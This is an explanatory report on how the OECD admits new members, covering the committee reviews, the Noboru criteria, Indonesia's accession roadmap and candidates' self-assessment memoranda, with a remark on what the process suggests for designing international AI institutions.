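# OECD accession roadmaps and the committee-by-committee review of candidate countries

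## The OECD and how a country joins it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. It grew out of the body that administered Marshall Plan aid in Europe after the Second World War, and it has operated under its present treaty, the OECD Convention, since 1961. Its members use it to collect comparable statistics, discuss one another's policies and write common standards in fields such as bribery, chemical safety and, since 2019, artificial intelligence.

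A country can join the OECD only if the existing members invite it. Before they do, about 25 specialist committees compare its laws and practices with OECD standards, and the country normally has to change some of its laws. The OECD has its own reasons for wanting new members. In the late 2000s it explained that its members' share of world production was shrinking and that it needed closer links with other countries to remain influential.

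The OECD's accession procedure is relevant to people designing international AI institutions because experts examine a country's domestic law before it can join. Many treaties let a state join by signing and ratifying them, and the other parties find out later whether its laws match its promises. An AI body that followed the OECD's approach could ask for a country's statute on, say, the safety testing of advanced models, and evidence that a regulator enforces it, before giving that country a seat. However, the experts only advise and governments decide, so politics can also affect who is admitted.

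### The Council, the Secretariat and the committees

The Council is the OECD's governing body. Every member country has a representative on it, usually an ambassador, and the European Commission also takes part. Once a year it meets at the level of ministers. The Council controls the accession process from the decision to open talks to the decision to invite the candidate to join, which must be unanimous. It starts from the committees' assessments but may also weigh "any other considerations it deems appropriate", so a candidate that satisfies every committee may still not be invited. The Council can also raise political issues with the candidate at any point.

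The Secretariat is the OECD's permanent staff, led by a Secretary-General, currently Mathias Cormann. Its officials have no vote. When a country applies, they gather the information the Council uses to decide whether to open talks. Later they draft the roadmap (which sets the terms for that candidate), write background reports for the committees and coordinate the reviews. This gives them more influence than their formal position suggests, because most committee delegates have full-time jobs in their own ministries and will know a distant country's competition law or data rules mainly from the Secretariat's report.

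The substantive committees consist of officials and experts from member governments, with one committee for each broad field, such as competition, investment, environment or digital policy. They do most of the organisation's policy work, including drafting new standards and monitoring how countries apply existing ones. According to the OECD's annual update on standard-setting (OECD, 2025), they must now also discuss the relevance and impact of their standards each time they renew their mandates. In an accession review, the committee that wrote and maintains the standards also examines the candidate. The examiners therefore know the standards well, but nobody from outside the organisation checks whether those standards suit the candidate.

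During accession, the committees judge whether the candidate is willing and able to take on the duties of membership in their field. Many candidates are already familiar with the committees when the review starts, because the OECD lets non-members attend some of them as observers or participants. At the time of the first modern accession round, 25 non-members were doing so across 43 committees and main working groups.

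### Peer review

The committees normally work by peer review, in which officials from several governments examine another government's policies, question its representatives and agree on conclusions.

A typical review begins with a questionnaire to the government. Secretariat staff then visit the capital to talk to ministries, and often to businesses, unions or academics, before writing a draft report. The committee discusses the draft with a delegation from the country, and delegates from one or two other countries often lead the questioning. The committee then settles the conclusions and recommendations, usually by consensus, and may check some years later what the government did about them.

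No court enforces any of this, and the committee cannot fine anyone. When the method works, it works through publicity and the discomfort of explaining a poor record to colleagues whom delegates will meet again in six months. Each examiner's own government will also face examination, which gives delegates a reason to be fair and perhaps gentle.

An accession review uses the same tools as a review of a member country, but the reviewing governments have more leverage because they also decide whether to admit the candidate. A member can ignore a recommendation it dislikes and keep its seat.

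### Legal instruments and their force

OECD standards mostly take the form of legal instruments, a broad term for the formal texts that members adopt within the organisation. By the OECD's count of June 2025, the organisation had produced around 500 of them since its creation, and 270 were in force. They fall into five main kinds:

- Decisions bind every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted them. One of them controls the movement across borders of waste destined for recovery.
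- International agreements bind the states that become parties to them. The best known is the Anti-Bribery Convention, which is open to non-members too.
- Recommendations do not bind in law, but they carry a political expectation that governments will do their best to follow them. The Recommendation on Merger Review is one, and so is the 2019 AI Recommendation, which contains the OECD AI Principles.
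- Declarations state general principles or long-term aims and are not legally binding. The Declaration on International Investment and Multinational Enterprises dates from 1976.
- Arrangements and understandings are negotiated texts among some of the members, also without binding force in law. The main example limits the terms on which governments support export credits.

The great majority of the 270 OECD standards are not binding. The OECD still reports a high level of implementation, which it attributes to the evidence behind the standards, their adoption by consensus, and the toolkits and periodic reviews that support them. This is the OECD's assessment of its own standards, and most of the countries it covers helped write them.

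The OECD uses the French term *acquis* for the body of rules and standards that a new member takes on. According to the OECD, a candidate accepts the *acquis* by accepting all the organisation's internal rules and taking a position on every existing instrument, whether or not it is binding. The candidate does not have to accept every instrument in full and may negotiate reservations, but it must defend each reservation before a committee.

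OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, but they have considerable practical force while a country is seeking membership, because the OECD requires candidates to bring their legislation, policy and practice into line with its standards. Suppose a country lets a minister approve large mergers with no independent analysis of their effect on competition, contrary to a Recommendation. An existing member that does this faces, at worst, criticism in the Competition Committee. A candidate must disclose the gap, and the committee can ask for an amendment to the law and withhold a favourable opinion until parliament passes it. Even then, any single member government can block the invitation to join.

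Most of that leverage disappears when a country joins, which is one reason new members must keep reporting. The standards also change during the reviews. Between May 2024 and June 2025, the Council adopted 15 new or updated instruments.

### The route to membership

The full procedure has nine steps.

1. The Council decides to open accession discussions, either on its own initiative or after a written request from the country.
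2. The Secretariat prepares an accession roadmap for that country, and the Council adopts it.
3. The candidate submits an Initial Memorandum, its own assessment of how far it meets each OECD legal instrument.
4. The substantive committees review the candidate's laws, policies and practices, and ask for changes.
5. Each committee, once satisfied that its review is complete, gives the Council a formal opinion.
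6. The candidate makes a Final Statement of the obligations it accepts, with any agreed reservations.
7. The Council decides unanimously to invite the candidate, and the two sides sign an accession agreement.
8. The candidate completes its domestic ratification and deposits its instrument of accession with the French government. It is a member from that day.
9. The new member sends post-accession reports to the committees named in its agreement.

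The candidate pays for the process, which has no deadline. The OECD assesses each country separately and says the pace depends on how quickly the candidate supplies information and acts on the committees' recommendations.

### The candidates since 2007

Seventeen countries have entered the modern procedure. Most of the dates below come from the OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*, and those for Thailand come from a later OECD overview.

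| Country | Talks opened | Roadmap adopted | Invitation | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | May 2007 | November 2007 | December 2009 | May 2010 |
| Slovenia | May 2007 | November 2007 | May 2010 | July 2010 |
| Israel | May 2007 | November 2007 | May 2010 | September 2010 |
| Estonia | May 2007 | November 2007 | May 2010 | December 2010 |
| Russia | May 2007 | November 2007 | None | Process ended February 2022 |
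| Latvia | 29 May 2013 | 15 October 2013 | May 2016 | 1 July 2016 |
| Colombia | 29 May 2013 | 19 September 2013 | May 2018 | 28 April 2020 |
| Lithuania | 9 April 2015 | 8 July 2015 | May 2018 | 5 July 2018 |
| Costa Rica | 9 April 2015 | 8 July 2015 | May 2020 | 25 May 2021 |
| Argentina | 25 January 2022 | 26 March 2024 | None yet | Candidate |
| Brazil | 25 January 2022 | 10 June 2022 | None yet | Candidate |
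| Bulgaria | 25 January 2022 | 10 June 2022 | None yet | Candidate |
| Croatia | 25 January 2022 | 10 June 2022 | None yet | Candidate |
| Peru | 25 January 2022 | 10 June 2022 | None yet | Candidate |
| Romania | 25 January 2022 | 10 June 2022 | None yet | Candidate |
| Indonesia | 20 February 2024 | 29 March 2024 | None yet | Candidate |
| Thailand | June 2024 | July 2024 | None yet | Candidate |

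Countries that began the accession process at about the same time have often joined years apart. Colombia received its roadmap a few weeks before Latvia but took more than six and a half years to become a member, while Latvia took less than three. Lithuania and Costa Rica received their roadmaps on the same day, and Lithuania joined almost three years earlier. Latvia and Lithuania were already in the European Union and had rewritten much of their law to join it, which probably helped, although two pairs of countries are weak evidence for a general rule.

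Some of the delay falls outside the committees' reviews. Colombia received its invitation in May 2018 and took almost two more years to complete the domestic steps. Russia is the only candidate whose accession process the Council has ended outright. The Council did so on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The group that received roadmaps in June 2022 has now spent about four and a half years on the reviews, longer than Chile, Latvia or Lithuania needed for the whole accession process, and none of its members has yet joined. Romania is the closest. On 1 September 2026, President Nicușor Dan announced that the country had met all 25 groups of technical conditions (Gheorghe, 2026, *România a bifat toate condițiile tehnice pentru OCDE*). In October the chief negotiator, Luca Niculescu, by then prime minister-designate, still spoke of one "small detail"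 for a new government to resolve. In November, as prime minister, he said Romania had received 24 of the 25 formal opinions (Dumitrescu, 2026, *România, pe ultima sută de metri pentru aderarea la OCDE*). Draghici (2026), in *Luca Niculescu merge la Paris, în plin proces de aderare a României*, gave the same figure on 3 December and noted that the members still had to make a unanimous decision. The later figure is the better one to use because it counts the opinions that committees have issued, whereas a government may believe it has met a committee's conditions some time before the committee agrees.

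No country seems to have become a candidate since Thailand. In October, Niculescu counted 38 members and eight candidates (AGERPRES, *PM-designate Niculescu on Romania's accession to OECD*, 2026), which matches the table.

Ukraine is the country most likely to change that number. It submitted an updated membership application to the OECD in June 2026, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said after meeting Cormann that he hoped for candidate status in the autumn (Бордовський, 2026, *Україна сподівається отримати статус кандидата на членство в ОЕСР вже цієї осені*). Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko had by then received three OECD reviews of Ukraine, on infrastructure, public administration and justice, and expected talks to begin soon (Радіо Свобода, *Свириденко розраховує на старт переговорів щодо членства в ОЕСР «найближчим часом»*).

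By early December Ukraine had completed the legal procedure for joining the Anti-Bribery Convention, a step that Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha described as a milestone on the way to membership (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact*). He called full membership a strategic goal, but his reported remarks mention no decision by the Council to open talks (Дага, 2026, *Повноправне членство в ОЕСР залишається стратегічною метою України*). Ukraine thus appears to be bound by one of the OECD's few binding agreements and to have completed several sector reviews, while still waiting for the first step of the accession procedure.

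## Opening talks and writing the roadmap

Ukraine is waiting for the Council to decide whether to open accession discussions, and the Council has no duty to accept its application. Member governments choose which countries to examine, and on what terms, before any committee starts work on a candidate.

### The four Noboru criteria

The OECD had no agreed method for choosing candidates until 2004. It began with 20 members in 1961, admitted four more by 1973 and then nobody for about two decades. Six countries joined between 1994 and 2000, and sixteen others had expressed an interest by 2004. *A Strategy for Enlargement and Outreach* (Noboru, 2004) proposed that the OECD choose candidates deliberately instead of handling such requests ad hoc. Seiichiro Noboru, a Japanese ambassador, wrote the report as chair of a working group on enlargement.

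His group disagreed about whom to let in. Ten countries joined the European Union in 2004, six of them from outside the OECD, and some delegations thought the OECD could not ignore the imbalance. Others feared that admitting countries simply because they had applied would fill the organisation with members from one region. The group settled on four criteria that leave room for both views:

- Like-mindedness means that a country broadly shares the members' values. The group agreed on two yardsticks, a market-based economy and democratic principles. Several more, including human rights, the rule of law and income per head, had only partial support.
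- A significant player is a country that can contribute to peer learning across all the key committees, or one whose policies affect the members through economic ties. It does not need a large economy.
- Mutual benefit means that the OECD must gain from the accession as well as the new member. Noboru treated it as an umbrella test of whether a country is like-minded enough and significant enough, and he accepted that the judgement is largely subjective.
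- Global considerations concern the balance of the whole membership, including its spread across regions and its range of approaches to policy.

Noboru derived these criteria from the committees' work. Peer review works best among governments that share basic values and have useful experience to offer, so the OECD needs like-minded members. Its standards carry more weight elsewhere if influential economies helped write them, so it also needs significant players. He saw that a significant newcomer might dilute the shared values and slow rule-making, but he expected values to converge over years of working together. Russia's candidacy gives little support to that expectation, since the Council put the talks on hold in 2014 and later ended them. But Russia never became a member, so its case does not show whether membership would have had more effect than candidacy.

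The criteria leave the Council wide discretion. Noboru reported that his group had no unanimous definition of like-mindedness and that neither like-mindedness nor significance could readily be measured. He also recorded the argument that no criterion should be used to exclude countries. Yet he considered the choice of candidates the most critical stage, because the later reviews were mainly technical and left less room for politics.

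He was similarly flexible about the number of members. His group worked with a rough figure of 40 to 45, the most the Secretariat thought the existing working methods could handle. If all eight current candidates joined, the OECD would have 46 members.

### What the 2017 Framework added

By 2017, six more countries had applied in writing within a year, and the members wanted a more consistent way to compare applicants. In the OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017), they kept the four Noboru criteria, chose not to rank them, and specified the evidence the Secretary-General must bring to the Council.

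Much of this evidence concerns a country's "state of readiness", meaning how far it has already moved towards OECD standards and working methods. The Secretary-General reports whether the country:

- is making progress towards joining the Anti-Bribery Convention and the OECD's investment declaration, and has adhered to its corporate governance principles;
- belongs to two international tax bodies, one on the exchange of tax information and one on profit shifting by multinational companies;
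- is making progress towards the Codes of Liberalisation, which are binding rules on opening markets to foreign capital and services;
- has adhered to the Recommendations on statistics and internet policy;
- has taken part in OECD committees, completed at least one peer review and supplied data for at least one of the main OECD publications;
- has agreed to provide adequate resources for the accession process;
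- plays a constructive part in regional or global organisations.

Some of these items reveal much more than others. To adhere to the Recommendation on internet policy, a government sends the Secretary-General a letter and waits, usually for 15 days, to see whether any member objects, and nobody examines its laws. A country that wants to join the Anti-Bribery Convention often has to create a new criminal offence, make companies liable for it, and then undergo a full assessment. Even then, the Working Group on Bribery can refuse the country because its accession would not be of "mutual interest". Ukraine's progress with the Convention is therefore some of the stronger evidence it could offer, and its recent OECD reviews should also help.

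The Secretary-General must also report on the country's values, using the same indicators for every applicant. These include the World Justice Project's rule-of-law indicators, Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index and a United Nations human rights dashboard, with OECD averages where they exist. Another part of the report covers political commitment, including whether the country's leaders intend to use accession to drive domestic reform.

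The OECD set no pass mark for the indicators in its 2017 Framework. The Secretary-General supplies the information and the members use their own judgement, so a country can do well on most of the indicators and still have to wait. The Framework gave governments a common set of facts to debate, and because it is public, a country can also assess its own chances before it applies. The members thought that the OECD might eventually grow to 50 countries, a figure they described as neither a target nor a ceiling.

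### How the Council applied the criteria to Indonesia

In the OECD's *Council Resolution on Enlargement and Enhanced Engagement* (2007), ministers named Indonesia, Brazil, China, India and South Africa as countries for closer cooperation "with a view to possible membership". The Council opened accession discussions with Indonesia almost 17 years later, on 20 February 2024.

In the OECD's *Resolution of the Council on the Opening of Accession Discussions with Indonesia* (2024), the Council recalled the four criteria and summarised Indonesia's record in one short paragraph. It said that Indonesia had been a Key Partner (the OECD's term for the five countries named in 2007) and the first co-chair of the OECD's programme for Southeast Asia, had made progress towards the criteria in the Framework, and was determined to use accession to drive reform. Elsewhere, the Council cited its aim of closer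 ties with Southeast Asia and the Indo-Pacific, which fits the criterion of global considerations.

The resolution contains no separate finding on each criterion and no indicator scores. "Progress toward" the criteria is a modest standard, since a country can make progress while still far from meeting them. On values, the Council stated what it expects of every candidate and left Indonesia's compliance in practice to be confirmed during the accession process.

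Four months later, the OECD's *Resolution of the Council on the Opening of Accession Discussions with Thailand* (2024) used almost the same wording, with Thailand's credentials in place of Indonesia's. It added that the Council would consider future requests taking into account the OECD's capacity to manage them. The two texts show that the Council considered both countries eligible, but not how it weighed the criteria. Under the added clause, the Council could cite a shortage of staff or committee time as a reason to delay later applicants such as Ukraine.

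The Indonesian resolution required the roadmap to follow those adopted in 2022, the committees to give priority to the candidates from that year, and Indonesia to adopt all necessary legislative changes before the end of the process.

### Indonesia's roadmap, part by part

The roadmap that the OECD (2024) adopted for Indonesia on 29 March 2024 is a public 25-page document. The first 11 pages cover the terms and procedure, and the remaining 14 list the Core Principles for each committee.

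Indonesia's roadmap begins with the shared values set out in the OECD's 60th anniversary statement: individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law, human rights and open market economies. Indonesia must show its commitment to them in its dealings with the OECD and its members, who may also consider Indonesia's conduct in other international bodies. The Council reviews these questions regularly and can invite Indonesian representatives to special meetings about the Council's concerns. Disputes between Indonesia and a single member are not supposed to hold up the process, but that member can still veto accession at the end because the decision must be unanimous.

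Indonesia must accept the OECD Convention and the *acquis*, with no exceptions to the internal rules on matters such as budgets, staff and classified information. It must accept the substantive legal instruments in force on the day the Council invites it to join, and may enter reservations only in line with the practice of existing members. Before the Council can invite it, Indonesia must also conclude an agreement on the legal privileges and immunities that protect the OECD's independence.

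The Council chose seven subjects for the reviews: structural reform, open trade and investment, inclusive growth, governance, the environment, digitalisation and infrastructure. It covered some in much more detail than others. It wrote only one sentence on digitalisation, about an inclusive digital economy. On the environment, it covered the Paris Agreement, net-zero emissions by 2050 and an end to deforestation, and demanded effective action "on the ground". Under trade, it included opposition to economic coercion.

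Indonesia's roadmap names 26 committees to review the country, including the Investment Committee and the Shipbuilding Committee. The Secretary-General assesses Indonesia's position on any legal instrument that none of them covers.

Every committee must assess whether Indonesia is willing and able to implement the OECD legal instruments in the committee's field, and how its policies and practices compare with the best in the OECD. Suppose Indonesia had a merger law that followed the relevant Recommendation word for word, but its competition authority had too few staff to carry out investigations. The government might be willing to apply the Recommendation, but the committee could still find that it was unable to do so and that its practice fell well short of members' practice.

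The comparison with best practice matters most in fields with few legal instruments. It also gives a committee more discretion than a Recommendation, whose text governments have negotiated line by line, because best practice depends on what the committee's members admire. Committees may also look beyond OECD standards, for example at whether Indonesia has joined the major multilateral agreements that most members accept.

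The Core Principles are short statements of what a good system does, grouped by committee, and they help structure the comparison with best practice. The Competition Committee has three, on enforcing competition law, cooperating with foreign authorities and revising public policies that restrict competition more than necessary. The Environment Policy Committee has 21, including one on investigating and prosecuting violence against environmental defenders, so the reviews can extend well beyond economic policy.

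Most of the Core Principles contain no numbers or thresholds. For instance, the Committee on Statistics and Statistical Policy must look for the "professional independence" of Indonesia's statistical authorities, but it decides how much independence is enough. The lists are also explicitly non-exhaustive, and a committee may raise any other issue within its competence.

The discussions are confidential in principle, so that governments can speak frankly. The OECD and Indonesia may agree to release information, and the Secretary-General can authorise publication of the Secretariat's background reports before the process ends. Published versions should leave out the final evaluation on the two tests, which is for the Council only.

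The OECD charges Indonesia for staff time, missions, meetings, documents and translation, and for the work of integrating Indonesia into the organisation's activities. Billing starts when the roadmap is adopted, but it also covers costs incurred since the decision to open talks. Each year the Secretariat estimates the next year's spending, adds a margin for unexpected costs and asks for payment in advance. Unspent money carries over to the following year. When the process ends, the Council approves a final account, and whichever side owes a balance pays it.

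Indonesia's roadmap does not include an estimate of costs. In Chile's, the OECD (2007) estimated them at €4.14 million for 2007 to 2009, and Chile would pay more if the process took longer. That is a small sum for a national government. But candidates finance the staff who write the reports on them, a conflict of interest that would be more serious if the OECD could keep unspent money. Slow answers take more staff time and increase the bill, so a candidate also has a mild financial reason to answer quickly.

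The Council may change the roadmap during the process "in response to changing circumstances", and Indonesia has no right to hold it to the original terms. Indonesia can also face new obligations without any amendment, because it must assess itself against each legal instrument the OECD adopts after Indonesia submits its Initial Memorandum.

### How the roadmaps have changed

The table compares Indonesia's roadmap with those for Brazil, Peru and Chile, which was in the first modern accession round. The figures for Chile, Peru and Indonesia come from the lists of reviewing bodies in their roadmaps. The figure for Brazil comes from *Brazil's Accession to the OECD* (Bonucci, Kellner and colleagues, 2022), a briefing for the law firm Paul Hastings.

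| | Chile | Brazil | Peru | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap adopted | 30 November 2007 | 10 June 2022 | 10 June 2022 | 29 March 2024 |
| Time since talks opened | 6½ months | 4½ months | 4½ months | 38 days |
| Reviewing bodies | 20 | 26 | 24 | 26 |
| Candidate first confirmed the shared values | Not requested | Yes | Yes | Not requested |
| Policy areas set by the Council | None | Seven | Seven | Seven |
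| Climate and deforestation | Not in the Core Principles | Council policy area | Council policy area | Council policy area and Core Principles |
| Digital policy | Core Principles on privacy, security, broadband and spam | Council policy area | Council policy area | Council policy area and broader Core Principles |

Indonesia's list includes six committees that did not review Chile: those for senior budget officials, regulatory policy, regional development, education, health and shipbuilding. The Public Governance Committee had already examined budget procedures and regulatory quality in Chile's review, but education and health extended the process to public services that have little to do with trade or investment. The roadmap that the OECD (2022) adopted for Peru lists the same committees as Indonesia's except those for steel and shipbuilding.

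Other sources give different totals, so it helps to check which bodies each one includes. The GOPA Consortium's *Peru and the OECD* (2023), a briefing prepared for an EU-funded project, lists 23 committees for Colombia, 24 for Peru and 26 for Brazil. The Brazilian government's *Brazil advances in access to the OECD* also gives 26 for Brazil, but as the total for committees and working groups together. For Thailand, the OECD (2025) gave a figure of 25, which is safer to use than the 26 in Thailand NOW's *Thailand charts steady course toward OECD membership by 2030*. Some entries also pair a committee with a working party, and counting the working parties separately would give 28 bodies in Indonesia's roadmap.

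The Council has also tightened its approach to values. Chile's roadmap says that the Council "may" regularly review progress on values, while Peru's and Indonesia's commit it to doing so. In 2022 the Council also asked candidates to confirm their adherence to the OECD's values before the Secretary-General drafted their roadmaps. The Brazilian government's *Letter from the President of the Federative Republic of Brazil* (2022) bears the same date as the Council's decision to open talks, and Peru replied two days later, according to the GOPA Consortium. A promise that governments can make so quickly gives little information about their conduct, so the regular reviews are the more useful change.

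The roadmaps have expanded most on climate policy. For Chile, the Environment Policy Committee had three Core Principles, all about waste, though it also had to consider about forty Recommendations on other environmental subjects and carry out a general review of Chile's policy. Indonesia has to show a path to net-zero emissions, which Chile did not. In digital policy, Chile's principles covered personal data, security, broadband and spam. Indonesia's drop spam and add data sharing, children's safety online and trustworthy artificial intelligence.

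Other changes limit how much a candidate can refuse or postpone. Chile could accept an OECD instrument, reject it, accept it with reservations or accept it with a timetable, though the Council warned that it expected rejections and reservations to be rare. Indonesia's roadmap has no option to reject an instrument. Chile could also accept many instruments before its laws complied with them, as long as it undertook to change those laws within a reasonable period. Before the process ends, Indonesia must adopt every reform that a committee considers essential. This change is sensible because the OECD loses most of its leverage over a country once it joins.

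The Core Principles have become less closely tied to legal texts. In 2007 the Competition Committee's list for Chile had six principles, most of which cited a particular Recommendation or other OECD text by date. Indonesia's three competition principles cite none. Chile's officials could look up what governments had agreed, while Indonesia's have to find the relevant instruments themselves and then ask the committee what else it wants.

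### Choices in drafting a roadmap

The OECD Council mostly uses a standard text for its roadmaps. It adopted Argentina's roadmap three days before Indonesia's, with the same 26 committees and nearly identical wording, although the two countries have very different economies and histories with the organisation (OECD, 2024). In its resolutions, the Council refers to the need for equal treatment among candidates. A standard text also makes it harder for a member to write a grievance against a candidate into the terms, and it saves time, as Indonesia's 38 days suggest.

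The case for tailored terms is that candidates pose different risks. Before the Council opened talks with Brazil, the campaign network OECD Watch and its partners had identified what they called governance gaps in the country. They demanded that the OECD make closing those gaps a condition of accession, as OECD Watch's *Advocacy on Brazil's accession* recounts. FIDH, an international federation of human rights organisations, then welcomed the roadmap's attention to the environment and human rights in *OECD's accession roadmap may push Brazil to enact crucial reforms*.

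Much of what pleased these groups also applied to other candidates, however. The Council put the same passage on deforestation into Peru's roadmap on the same day and into Indonesia's two years later. A demand that began with concern about one country can thus become a standard term for others where it is also relevant.

In practice the OECD leaves most of the tailoring to the committees. Each committee decides which laws a candidate must change before it will give its opinion. This makes sense because competition officials, for example, know more about competition law than ambassadors do. But the specific demands on a country therefore emerge after the Council has adopted the public roadmap, in discussions that are normally confidential.

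Drafters must also choose between a closed list of criteria and an open one. The OECD's lists of policy areas and Core Principles are both non-exhaustive, and committees may consider standards from outside the OECD. A candidate can reasonably object that this lets a committee add demands after the government has committed money and political support to accession. The candidate has little bargaining power by then, because the Council does not decide until every committee has given its opinion. Bonucci and colleagues concluded that all 26 bodies reviewing Brazil were therefore equally important. Since committees usually work by consensus, a single delegation could press for a concession that nobody mentioned when the talks began.

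The argument for open lists is that closed ones go out of date. One of the four digital principles in Chile's roadmap concerned cooperation against spam, which was a reasonable priority in 2007 but would not make up a quarter of the list today. The 2022 candidates have been under review for more than four years, and a list fixed at the start would have missed much of what has happened in digital policy since. A closed list might also encourage governments to satisfy its wording and neglect related problems.

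This defence justifies updating the criteria, but it does not show that committees should be able to do so on their own. The Council can already amend a roadmap, and candidates already have to respond to new legal instruments. A stricter design could require the Council's approval for any demand outside the published list, or set a date after which a committee could add demands only in response to new facts. Requiring approval would cause delay, since the Council adopts roadmaps by consensus and amendments would presumably need the agreement of all 38 members too. Requiring written notice would be a modest improvement. At present a committee's chair "may" send the candidate a letter with the issues, recommendations and next steps, but does not have to.

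The last choice is how much to publish. A public roadmap helps future applicants prepare and lets outsiders assess a candidate against it. OECD Watch's *Brazil's OECD accession human rights recommendations* links problems such as underfunded ministries and weak enforcement to the relevant Core Principles. OECD Watch could have criticised Brazil without the published list, but it could not have shown the committees that its criticism fell within their terms of reference.

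Privacy helps at the review stage. Officials are more likely to admit that a regulator is failing if their words will not be reported in the press, and a government can accept advice more easily when its opponents cannot present it as an order from abroad. But privacy disadvantages people in the candidate country who know where the problems are. According to the GOPA Consortium, some observers thought that Peru's decision to keep its Initial Memorandum confidential significantly limited what civil society could contribute. The Washington Brazil Office's *Brazil accession to the OECD organization should secure civil society contribution* (2022) contains a related complaint that Brazil's roadmap fell short of expectations for broad participation by groups outside government.

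Secrecy also makes the promise of equal treatment hard to check. A committee may ask one candidate for a new law and accept a statement of intent from another, even if both have identical Core Principles. To find out, an outsider would need the committee's evaluations of both countries, which the OECD withholds when it publishes background reports. Publishing the evaluations after the Council decides would preserve frank discussion during the review and still let others compare the results.

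## The candidate's self-assessment

After the Council adopts a roadmap, the candidate's government writes an Initial Memorandum in which it assesses itself against the OECD's legal instruments. The technical reviews begin when the government submits this memorandum.

### How many instruments it covers

In its roadmap for Indonesia, the OECD asks the country to assess itself against every instrument in force that applies to all OECD members. This includes the instruments Indonesia already adheres to, which it may not yet apply in full.

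Published totals of OECD instruments range from 230 to more than 270, partly because officials count different things. Peru's finance minister, Contreras Miranda, told Congress in *Memorando Inicial y el acceso a la OCDE* (2023) that 251 instruments existed but that the OECD would assess Peru against only 230. Brazil also worked from a list of 230, of which 208 were not binding, according to *O Memorando em Números* (2022), a summary by Casa Civil, the Brazilian president's chief-of-staff office. Latvia took a position on some 250 instruments in its 2014 memorandum (OECD, 2014).

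Bulgarian National Radio's *MFA has started work on Bulgaria's OECD accession documents* gives a figure of 257 for Bulgaria, and Dumitrescu's *Romania closer to OECD accession after 18th approval* gives more than 270 for Romania. Both countries received their roadmaps on the same day as Brazil and Peru, so the higher numbers probably do not mean a stricter examination. They look more like counts of all OECD legal instruments in force, which the OECD put at 270 in June 2025.

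Governments also seem to have some freedom to choose how much detail to include. Brazil's memorandum was 1,170 pages long, or about five pages for each instrument. Contreras Miranda described Peru's as a short document that did not need extensive drafting.

### From first draft to the committees

The work usually goes through five stages:

1. The government assigns each instrument to a ministry or agency, which assesses the country's position and drafts an entry.
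2. A coordinating office collects the entries and sends the draft to the OECD Secretariat.
3. The Secretariat reviews the draft, and the government makes any appropriate changes.
4. The government formally submits the memorandum to the Secretary-General. In Bulgaria the cabinet first had to approve the text, as Bulgaria's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Government Approved the Initial Memorandum of the Republic of Bulgaria* records.
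5. Each committee receives the parts that concern its own field. The Secretariat coordinates the treatment of instruments that more than one committee will review.

The Secretariat's check is more like editing than auditing. In Chile's roadmap, the OECD said its staff would help Chile improve the memorandum so that it "responds as much as possible to the OECD Members' expectations". Peru was still working through the OECD's comments on individual entries in May 2023, weeks before it submitted its memorandum. This help prevents misunderstandings about what an instrument requires and shows the Secretariat early where a government is unsure. But the committees never see the first draft, which may have been more candid.

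### Accepting an instrument, planning changes or seeking a reservation

Indonesia can take one of three positions on an instrument:

- It can accept the instrument and report that its laws, policies and practices already match it.
- It can accept the instrument and report a gap. It should then propose an action plan that explains how it will change its laws, policies or practices, with a schedule.
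- It can ask for a reservation, which limits what it accepts, or an observation, which is a statement attached to its acceptance.

The OECD allows reservations and observations only if they are in line with its members' practice. Suppose several members had reserved the right to limit foreign ownership of airlines. Indonesia could reasonably ask for the same right, but it could not ask to be excused from a rule that every member applies in full. This is fair in one sense, since a newcomer gets the exceptions that members allow themselves. But members could also protect their interests when they negotiated the text, and a candidate with an unusual problem could not.

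In 2007 Chile could still reject an instrument outright, but it had to justify each reservation in its memorandum and explain any rejection. The Council warned that using these options could affect its final decision. Chile's reservations to the Codes of Liberalisation also had to reflect the laws then in force, so it could not use them to leave room for new restrictions later.

Costa Rica, which received its roadmap in 2015, shows how these positions end up in the final terms. In its Final Statement (Spanish text available from CONARE, the council of the country's public university rectors), Costa Rica accepted all the substantive instruments then in force, with observations in five annexes. It also asked for more time on eight instruments on chemicals, and the OECD Council told it to report on them in 2024, three years after it joined (OECD, 2022).

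### One instrument, from text to action plan

Peru kept its memorandum confidential, but its finance ministry described in some detail the assessment of one instrument, a multilateral tax convention against profit shifting by multinational companies. The convention lets governments amend many of their bilateral tax treaties at once instead of renegotiating each one. Under one provision, a company can lose a treaty's benefits if obtaining them was a principal purpose of its arrangements.

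The ministry had to decide whether Peru was applying these rules. It classed Peru as "not aligned" because Congress had not ratified the convention, which Peru had adopted in 2018. Earlier in the same presentation, Contreras Miranda listed the 2018 adoption among Peru's achievements on tax. Both statements were accurate, so counting the instruments a country has signed is a poor way to judge what it applies.

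The remedy was ratification, and in October 2023 *Avances en el proceso de adhesión del Perú a la OCDE* (Contreras Miranda, 2023) included approval of the convention among Peru's next steps. It gave no separate date for approval, although the government aimed to finish all the evaluations and reforms in 2026. A full action plan on the Indonesian model would need a schedule, but a finance minister can promise only a date for sending a convention to Congress, not a date for the vote.

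Argentina's Congress ratified the same convention on 7 May 2025, six months before the government submitted its self-assessment, according to the OECD's *Remarks for the presentation of Argentina's Initial Memorandum* (2025). Argentina could therefore report the convention as ratified, whereas Peru had reported a gap.

The tax convention was an unusually clear case. Of the 61 instruments for which Peru's finance ministry was responsible, it considered 67% fully aligned, 28% (about 17) aligned "with pending issues" and 3% not aligned, while the remaining 2% did not apply. The two instruments that were not aligned were the tax convention and one concerning investment statistics. A committee has most reason to question the "pending issues" category, because it could cover anything from a missing form to the lack of a regulator.

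### How long candidates take

| Country | Roadmap adopted | Memorandum submitted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 15 October 2013 | 14 February 2014 | 4 months |
| Brazil | 10 June 2022 | 30 September 2022 | Under 4 months |
| Peru | 10 June 2022 | 7 June 2023 | 12 months |
| Indonesia | 29 March 2024 | June 2025 | 14 months |
| Argentina | 26 March 2024 | November 2025 | Over 19 months |
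| Thailand | July 2024 | No confirmed date | – |

Brazil's date comes from Máximo's *Brazil files initial memorandum, moves one step closer to joining OECD* (2022), Peru's from Contexto, and Indonesia's from the OECD (2025).

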